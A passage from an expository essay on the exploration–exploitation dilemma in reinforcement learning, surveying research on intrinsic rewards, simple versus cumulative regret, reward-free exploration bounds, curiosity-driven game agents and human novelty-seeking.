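Simpler exploration rules did poorly. Choosing the least-tried action in each state was no better than moving at random. Heading for the least-visited states beat random movement in the mazes but did worse than random in the other two kinds of world. Q-learning on past information gains generally did worse than random movement, which fits the failure Sun and colleagues saw. The planner's extra information was also useful. When Little and Sommer interrupted the agents and used the agents' models to plan routes, the planner was among the best in every kind of world.

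Each agent began with a prior that matched how the worlds were generated. The results therefore measure how well planning works for an agent with suitable beliefs. Little and Sommer leave the study of false priors to future work.

### Several goals under one name

The second premise of the argument that exploration is exploitation is that exploring well means gaining as much information as possible. Researchers also use "pure exploration" for other goals, such as reaching every state, visiting all states equally often or, in bandits, finding the best arm. A policy that serves one of these goals may do badly at another.

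Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025), in *Merits of Curiosity*, compared agents that explored for six different intrinsic rewards, meaning rewards the agent generates itself.

| Intrinsic reward | What earns the agent more |
|---|---|
| Novelty | Reaching a state it has rarely visited |
| Surprise | A move whose result it thought improbable |
| Information gain | A move whose result changes its model a lot |
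| Naive empowerment | Reaching a state where, by its current model, its actions have many different and predictable results |
| Maximum occupancy | Improbable results together with varied choices of its own |
| Successor-predecessor | Reaching a state that is hard to reach from most others |

They scored the agents on state discovery (the share of states reached), model accuracy (how close the agent's estimated probabilities came to the true ones) and uniform visitation (how evenly the agent spread its time over all states). The worlds had 100 states arranged in rooms and corridors. Some contained a "sink" room, with 50 extra one-way connections leading into it, and some a "source" room, with 50 leading out. Others had a room where every action led to a random neighbouring state, or a mixture of all these.

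Across 135 variants of these worlds, agents that sought information gain did best on average at state discovery and model accuracy, and agents that sought novelty did best at uniform visitation. But the ranking changed with the type of world. In worlds with a sink, novelty seekers did better at state discovery, because information seekers try every action to see where it leads, and many actions led back to the sink. In worlds with a source, building an accurate model required returning to the source room many times to try all its exits. Novelty seekers avoided going back because they had already been there.

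The layout mattered as much as the special rooms. In one test, Gruaz and colleagues kept a small sink room and rearranged the other 96 states from a straight line into a branching tree. Novelty was among the best rewards for state discovery and model accuracy on the line, but among the worst on the tree. An agent that seeks novelty sometimes prefers an action it knows leads to a rarely visited state over one it has never tried, so it can miss whole branches.

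Agents that sought surprise eventually spent much of their time in the random room, as the Shannon agent does beside a source of noise. Agents that sought naive empowerment did badly everywhere because their initial model gave every action the same spread of possible results. Unexplored places therefore appeared to offer no control, so these agents stayed where they had already been.

*Merits of Curiosity* therefore partly supports the sceptic. Learning the exits of a source room and spreading visits evenly are both reasonable aims for a pure explorer, and an agent can't do both perfectly in the same 2,000 steps. But this conflict is between two definitions of exploration, and a knowledge seeker has only the first as its goal. A designer who also wants even coverage has to add that goal.

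Gruaz and colleagues tested agents rewarded for both novelty and information gain. An agent that weighted the two equally came close to the best score on all three measures in every class of world. An agent with three parts information gain to one part novelty sometimes discovered states faster than one that sought information alone. Mixing the rewards brings back the need to choose a weight, as separate drives for reward and information did. In these simulations the choice made little difference, since both mixtures almost always scored close to the best.

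The simulations compared practical approximations, not the theory's ideal agents. The information-gain reward measured only how much a move changed the agent's predictions for that same move. All the agents planned with a fixed model. All except the one that sought maximum occupancy also chose their actions partly at random, and the amount of randomness was tuned separately for each reward, measure and class of world. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) reports that information gain led to more thorough exploration than novelty did, both for an agent that stored its model as a table and for Dreamer, which learns its model with a neural network. This agrees with the average result of Gruaz and colleagues, but their results in sink worlds show that it doesn't hold everywhere.

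### What it costs to compute the plan

If an agent's hypothesis class contains every computable environment, no program can compute the agent's best information-seeking plan exactly, for the same reason that AIXI is incomputable. With a smaller class, the plan is computable but slow to compute. Sun and colleagues give an exact method whose running time grows exponentially with the number of steps the agent looks ahead.

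In some environments, the expected information gain is infinite, so the agent can't use it to compare plans. Sun and colleagues describe an endless row of slot machines, each with more possible outcomes than the one before, so the first pull of each machine teaches the agent more than the first pull of the last. If the number of machines within reach grows fast enough, the expected gain is infinite for any positive discount factor. Sun and colleagues conclude that the total information in an environment, or the speed at which it grows, has to be limited.

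Planning time also depends on the number of hypotheses. In AIXIjs, the agent simulates several hundred possible futures before each action, and Aslanides reports that a Bayesian agent spends well over 99% of its running time choosing actions. Aslanides estimates that, in the worst case, planning time grows in proportion to the number of hypotheses for a reward seeker, but with the square of that number for a knowledge seeker, because of the entropy calculation at each simulated step.

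The number of hypotheses rises quickly with what the agent doesn't know. In a 10-by-10 maze, one rewarding tile has at most 100 possible positions, and two have at most 4,950 combinations of positions. By these estimates, adding the second tile multiplies the computation needed for planning by about 50 for the reward seeker and about 2,450 for the knowledge seeker. If the agent doesn't know where the walls are either, even a 6-by-6 maze has about 70 billion possible layouts, too many for an ordinary computer to store.

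The square may overstate the difference. At each simulated step, the agent goes through its list of hypotheses once to update them and again to compute the entropy. The second pass adds to the running time rather than multiplying it, so a careful program should need only a few times as long as the reward seeker's. Even so, the agent must be able to list its hypotheses, which it can't do if its model is a neural network with continuous weights. *VIME* (2016), which treats every setting of a model's parameters as a hypothesis, describes computation as the biggest practical issue with maximising information gain.

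A knowledge seeker therefore still faces the dilemma as a planning problem, and the problem may be harder for it than for a reward seeker. Aslanides's agents typically looked 2 to 12 steps ahead, but an agent that counts every step equally has to look 13 steps ahead before it will visit the library.

The dilemma also remains in the sense of an unavoidable loss, though a knowledge seeker's loss is measured in bits. Suppose the agent has 20 steps left. If it makes the trip and there is no library, it gains 4.6 bits instead of the 6 it would have gained by staying. If it stays and there is a library, it gains 6 bits instead of the 16.7 it could have gained by making the trip. No plan avoids both losses, because the agent doesn't know beforehand whether there is a library.

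The conflict between aims does not come back, because both possible losses are in bits.

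## What pure exploration earns when reward is counted

A knowledge seeker avoids a conflict of aims by not counting reward, but most people who build agents eventually want reward. Pure exploration helps them only if someone later uses what the agent has learned. How much it helps depends on whether reward counts during learning.

### Regret during a test and regret after it

Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz contrast two kinds of trial in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (2008). In a trial of treatments for a severe disease, every patient who gets the worse treatment suffers for it, so the results during the trial matter. A company that tests several formulas for a skin cream cares mainly about the one it will sell.

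The medical trial needs low cumulative regret, the total reward lost over all pulls, which is what the Lai-Robbins bound limits. The company needs low simple regret, which counts only the final choice:

simple regret = (average payout of the best arm) − (average payout of the arm chosen at the end)

Suppose cream A satisfies 60% of users and cream B 50%. The company gives each cream to 500 testers and sells the one that does better. Bubeck and colleagues' bound for equal sampling limits the expected simple regret to 0.1 · e^(−5), or about 0.0007. Over a million sales, that is an expected loss of at most about 670 satisfied customers. With 1,000 testers for each cream, 500 more people would get cream B, and about 50 fewer of them would be satisfied than if they had used A, but the bound on the expected loss from sales would fall to about 5 customers.

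A standard bandit algorithm would give cream B to far fewer testers. Bubeck and colleagues prove that this eventually makes the final choice worse. Suppose an algorithm's cumulative regret after n pulls is at most a multiple of f(n) on every problem where arms pay 0 or 1. Then for any three or more arms with different payout probabilities, all below 1, there is some ordering of the arms for which

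simple regret ≥ (Δ/2) · e^(−D · f(n))

Here Δ is the gap between the two best arms and D is a constant that depends on the arms. The slower cumulative regret grows, the higher this lower limit on simple regret. The proof runs roughly as follows:

1. An algorithm with low cumulative regret can pull an arm that looks bad only rarely, at most some multiple of f(n) times.
2. Suppose the best arm has paid nothing so far. It looks like an arm that never pays, so the algorithm seldom pulls it. The probability of such a losing run shrinks exponentially with its length, but the run is short.
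3. The worst arm may have paid nothing either. The algorithm then can't tell the best arm from the worst, and averaged over all orderings of the arms, it fails to choose the best at least half the time.

The proof needs a third arm that does pay, because otherwise the algorithm would lose nothing by pulling the other two.

A good bandit algorithm keeps cumulative regret to the order of ln n over n pulls, so its simple regret can't fall faster than some power of n. With equal sampling, simple regret falls exponentially. When n grows from 1,000 to 1,000,000, ln n only doubles, so the bandit algorithm samples an arm that looks bad about twice as many times, while equal sampling samples it a thousand times as many.

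The theorem matters less in practice than it may seem to. Bubeck and colleagues say it should be read as a result about very large n, where simple regret is often too small for a computer to measure. With many arms and a moderate number of pulls, the ranking can reverse. In one of their simulations with 20 arms, sampling by upper confidence bounds soon concentrated on the promising arms and led to better final choices than equal sampling, which gave each arm only a twentieth of its pulls.

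They also show how to turn a pure explorer's knowledge into cumulative reward. After the nth exploratory pull, their construction makes n pulls of the arm the explorer now recommends, so by pull 10,000 it has explored only 140 times. If the explorer's simple regret goes to zero, the average loss per pull does too. A knowledge seeker has no reason to repeat a pull that teaches it nothing, so someone who wants reward has to add this schedule.

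### Finding the best arm

In best-arm identification, an algorithm must name the best arm with as little chance of error as possible. In one version, it has a fixed number of pulls. In another, called (ε, δ)-PAC, it can stop at any time but must then name an arm within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. *Revisiting Simple Regret* (2022) traces the (ε, δ)-PAC version through earlier work that found matching upper and lower bounds on the number of pulls.

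With a fixed number of pulls, the difficulty depends on the gaps between the arms. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) measures it as

H = Σ 1/Δᵢ²

where Δᵢ is how far arm i falls short of the best and the sum runs over the worse arms. An arm that falls short by 0.01 adds 10,000 to H, as much as a hundred arms that fall short by 0.1. For K arms and n pulls, a known strategy has a simple regret of order e^(−c·n/(H·ln K)), where c is a constant, and no strategy can do much better.

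Suppose there are 20 arms, and one is worse than the best by 0.01 and eighteen by 0.1. H is then 11,800. Ignoring constants, the strategy needs about 35,000 pulls before its errors begin to shrink quickly, while equal sampling needs 200,000. The strategy saves pulls by learning little about arms that are clearly bad.

A knowledge seeker has no reason to pull bad arms less often. If it starts by considering every payout probability equally likely, how much it learns from another pull depends mainly on how often it has already pulled that arm. If it looks only one step ahead, it therefore pulls all the arms about equally often, and gets precise estimates of the odds even for bad arms that nobody will use. Maximising information is thus a different goal from finding the best arm, even though both ignore reward during the test.

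Best-arm identification can also be stricter than a user needs. If the best arm gives a reward 60% of the time and the algorithm picks one that gives a reward 59% of the time, the answer counts as wrong, although its simple regret is only 0.01. *Revisiting Simple Regret* calls simple regret the least understood measure of pure exploration.

### Exploring before the reward is known

Outside bandit problems, an agent must also learn how to reach the states it will test. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) ask how much exploration an agent needs before it can plan well for any reward specified later.

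Their setting has two phases. In the exploration phase, the agent acts for a number of episodes and sees where its actions lead, but receives no reward. In the planning phase, it receives a reward function and, without acting again, must use the data it has collected to find a policy whose expected total reward is within ε of the best. The same data must work for any number of reward functions, including ones chosen to make the task hard.

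The algorithm of Jin and colleagues works in four steps:

1. For each state and each step of an episode, it invents a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step, and uses an existing reinforcement learning algorithm to find policies that get there.
2. It collects data by repeatedly picking one of these policies at random and following it for an episode.
3. It estimates from the data where each action leads.
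4. For each reward function it receives, it plans as if these estimates were correct.

The algorithm ignores states that are almost impossible to reach. If no policy reaches a state with probability above one in a million, even a large reward there adds almost nothing to the expected total. A knowledge seeker might have to be more thorough, since observations in a state that is unimportant for reward can still help it distinguish between its hypotheses.

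For S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, the number of episodes needed is, up to constants, logarithms and smaller terms:

| Problem | Episodes |
|---|---|
| One reward function, known in advance | S · A · H² / ε² |
| Any reward function, lower bound | S² · A · H² / ε² |
| Any reward function, their algorithm | S² · A · H⁵ / ε² |

Preparing for every possible reward therefore takes at least about S times as many episodes as learning to maximize one known reward. With 20 states, an agent that explores this way for a single task takes about 20 times as long as necessary. If it would otherwise have to learn each task separately, exploring first could start to save time after about 20 tasks. Jin and colleagues call their algorithm nearly optimal, but the upper bound on the episodes it needs is still H³ times the lower bound, a factor of 1,000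 for ten-step episodes.

Later papers narrowed this gap. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) improved the bound with a method that doesn't rely on an algorithm built for low regret. According to *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Ménard and colleagues then removed another factor of H by using an exploration bonus proportional to 1/n instead of the usual 1/√n, where n is the number of visits to a state and action. These bounds still contain a factor of S². But if the agent only has to prepare for N fixed reward functions, the paper reports a bound that grows with S and the logarithm of N. Preparing for 1,000 tasks then takes only about three times as much exploration as preparing for ten.

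These bounds assume that the agent can list all the states. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) extends the approach to worlds with too many states to list, if a fixed number of features describes how those worlds behave. During the exploration phase, its agent rewards itself for visiting states where its estimates are uncertain. It has a single aim in this phase, much as a knowledge seeker does, and leaves the pursuit of reward to the planning phase.

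This doesn't work under every assumption about structure. *Reward-Free Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) gives another efficient algorithm, but cites a proof that the number of episodes needed can grow exponentially with H when only the best policy's action values have this simple form.

All these results depend on the agent starting afresh in every episode. An agent that falls into a pit loses only the rest of that episode. The theorems also don't count any reward the agent could have earned while exploring. A designer can therefore use them to decide how much exploration to do, assuming that its only drawback is the time it takes.

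### The entropy seekers that out-earned AIXI

In one of the Aslanides experiments, two agents that ignored reward earned clearly more of it on average than an agent that sought it. Aslanides compared the entropy-seeking Shannon and Square agents with an approximation of the Bayes-optimal reward seeker in the 10-by-10 maze with one rewarding tile. All three agents had the same prior, discounting and planning settings.

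The entropy seekers collected reward partly because the rewarding tile was the only source of noise in the maze, so they stayed there once they had found it. If the tile had given a reward every time, they would have had no reason to stay. If the maze had also contained a noisier tile that gave no reward, they could have spent their time there instead.

This explains why the entropy seekers did well, but not why the reward seeker did worse, since it had the same reason to find the tile and a better reason to stay there. Aslanides offered two explanations but believed neither, and left the question open. The planner might find it easier to search for entropy than for reward, but giving the reward seeker more than three times as many simulated futures produced a similar result. Or the code might contain a bug that affected only reward seekers, but the agents' code differed in just one line.

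The way the planner scales utility may have played some part. Before comparing actions, it divides each agent's utility by the range of possible values. When a tile has a 1% chance of being the rewarding one, the scaled advantage of visiting it rather than a tile known to be empty is about twice as large for the Square agent as for the reward seeker. A planner that samples a limited number of futures can more easily miss the smaller advantage. But if this were the problem, using more samples should have helped more than it did.

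The result doesn't contradict the theory, because a Bayes-optimal agent is best only on average over its hypotheses, which here cover every possible position of the tile. Aslanides used one fixed maze for all the runs, so an agent whose behavior happened to suit that maze could do better than the Bayes-optimal one. The reward seeker also only approximated the Bayes-optimal agent and looked six steps ahead, too few to reach a distant tile.

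The thesis reports that the reward seeker earned considerably less when its model treated the tiles as independent. The later paper by Aslanides and colleagues reports the opposite for what seems to be the same comparison, and leaves out the comparison with the entropy seekers. This is another reason not to rely on the reward figures until someone repeats the experiment.

The experiment shows that an agent with a poor planner may find reward sooner if it looks for something other than reward. We can learn little from it about knowledge seekers in the strict sense, because the KL-KSA doesn't stay on the rewarding tile to collect the reward.

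### Games played out of curiosity

In many games, a player has to reach new places to score, so an agent that seeks only new observations may score well without aiming to. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested this in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros. and simulated robots. The study is now mainly of historical interest, and its scores don't indicate what newer systems could achieve.

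The agents received no game score during training. A neural network tried to predict what the agent would see after each action, and the agent's reward was the size of the prediction error. This made the agents surprise seekers, related to the Shannon agent. Predicting every pixel worked badly, so the network predicted a simplified description of the screen. In one version, a second network with fixed random weights produced this description. In another, a network learned to describe the parts of the screen that help identify the agent's last action.

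Burda and colleagues also removed the signal that a game had ended, because it can reveal the goal. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, an agent can score highly just by trying to stay alive. Without the signal, the curious agents still avoided dying in many games, since death sent them back to an opening they could already predict.

The curious agent scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games with learned descriptions and in 70% with random ones. In Breakout, the pattern of remaining bricks becomes more complicated as the ball destroys them, so the agent also earned points by seeking surprise. In Super Mario Bros., an agent trained on 2,048 copies of the game at once discovered 11 levels. When two curious agents played Pong against each other, their rallies grew so long that the game's emulator broke down.

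Random play is easy to beat, however. Burda and colleagues say that curious agents sometimes scored about as well as agents trained on the score, but did worse than random play in other games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey. They suggest that curiosity works in many games because designers arrange them to lead a curious player forward. If so, the results depend on the games' design, and we shouldn't expect them to carry over to environments that nobody designed for players.

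An agent that had explored the first level of Super Mario Bros. out of curiosity did better on the second level than one that started from nothing. On the third level, which has a night-time colour scheme, earlier exploration helped only the agent with learned descriptions. The training used curiosity alone, so the results show that one round of exploration can help the next, but they don't measure how quickly the agent would learn to earn a specified reward.

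Burda and colleagues also tested the noisy-television problem, the practical version of the entropy seekers' attraction to noise. Their maze had nine rooms, with the goal in the room farthest from the start. An agent rewarded only for reaching the goal never found it, while one also rewarded for curiosity usually learned to reach it every time. They then added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, though with enough training the agents sometimes still learned to reach the goal consistently.

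Surprise seekers had the same weakness in the 2025 simulations by Gruaz and colleagues. The researchers scored agents only on exploration, so the results don't show how much reward a better explorer would later earn.

### People who keep looking

People may also face a version of the noisy-television problem. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (2025), Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues had volunteers search for money in a maze of 61 images. Each image had three disks below it, and clicking on one led to another image. Three of the images were goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs. Volunteers had to reach a goal five times and received its value each time.

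A path of six images led to the goals. Wrong turns led to two trap images, from which participants had to go back to the start of the path. From the fourth image, one disk led to a random member of a group of 50 images. Inside that group, two disks led to another random member and the third led back to the path. Participants knew there were three goals, but the design made it almost certain that each participant would reach the same goal all five times. Whether that goal was worth 2, 3 or 4 francs depended on chance.

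Modirshanechi and colleagues recruited 63 people and analysed data from 57. They excluded two who hadn't finished and four who had taken more than three times their group's average number of actions.

Participants who reached the 2-franc goal had good reason to look for a better one, since reaching the 4-franc goal on each of the remaining four rounds would have earned them 8 francs more. They searched longest and spent the most time among the random images. Their searches got no shorter from the second round to the fifth, although they could have worked out that the random images wouldn't lead to a better goal. Some participants whose goal was worth 4 francs also kept visiting the random images, even though no other goal would have earned them more.

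Poor memory doesn't easily explain this. When participants drew a map afterwards, each link on the main path was correct on at least 75% of the maps, and 30 of the 57 participants drew the whole path correctly.

Modirshanechi and colleagues then compared four models of the participants' choices. All four included a drive for money, and three added a second drive: one for novelty, one for information gain and one for surprise. They fitted the models to two thirds of the participants and tested them on the rest. The novelty model fit most people best, and the information-gain model came second. The novelty model predicted more than 40% of individual choices in the first round and more than 60% in the fifth, compared with 33% for guessing.

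An agent that seeks information gain loses interest in the random images once it has learned that they are random. But a novelty seeker values images it has rarely seen, and with 50 random images it can keep finding those for a long time. If the novelty model is right, the collapse argument doesn't apply to the participants, because their curiosity wasn't the kind for which exploring and exploiting coincide.

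The evidence has limits. The models had about 30 parameters, and Modirshanechi and colleagues describe them as summaries of behavior, not accounts of what happens in the mind. The participants were volunteers who answered advertisements on a university website, and the task charged them nothing for time or extra clicks. They might have explored less if each click had cost money.

### When learning first pays

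Suppose an agent earns a reward of 0.5 per step using what it already knows. It could instead explore for ten steps, earning nothing, and then earn 0.7 per step. Over T steps, exploring first earns more reward if 0.7 · (T − 10) is more than 0.5 · T, which is true when T is above 35.

If the agent discounts the future, earlier rewards count for more. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first ten steps carry 65% of the total weight, so later reward would have to be almost three times what the agent could earn now to make up for earning nothing in those steps. With a factor of 0.99, it would have to be only about 11% higher.

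Exploration may also put the agent at risk. Suppose there is a probability q that it falls into a trap while exploring and never earns anything again. Exploring first then pays if

0.7 · (1 − q) · (T − 10) > 0.5 · T

| Probability of a trap (q) | Exploring first pays if T is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 35 |
| 0.1 | 48 |
| 0.2 | 93 |
| 0.3 | never |

Once q is above about 29%, no horizon is long enough. A longer horizon makes the knowledge more valuable, but it also increases what the agent loses if it falls into the trap. The theorems on reward-free exploration avoid this difficulty by assuming the agent can start again.

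Having many later tasks also helps, because the agent can explore once and use what it learned for each task, as long as the tasks share an environment. An agent that has learned where every corridor in a building leads can deliver parcels, clean rooms or guide visitors there, but it has to start again in another building. If there is only one task and its reward is known from the start, the agent does better to explore with that reward in mind, since it can ignore corridors irrelevant to the task.

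Bubeck and colleagues give the example of a program that plays the board game Go and has limited time to simulate possible moves before it makes one. A simulated blunder takes as much computing time as a simulated good move and doesn't affect the real game, so the program loses no reward by simulating bad moves, only the time it could have spent on more informative ones.
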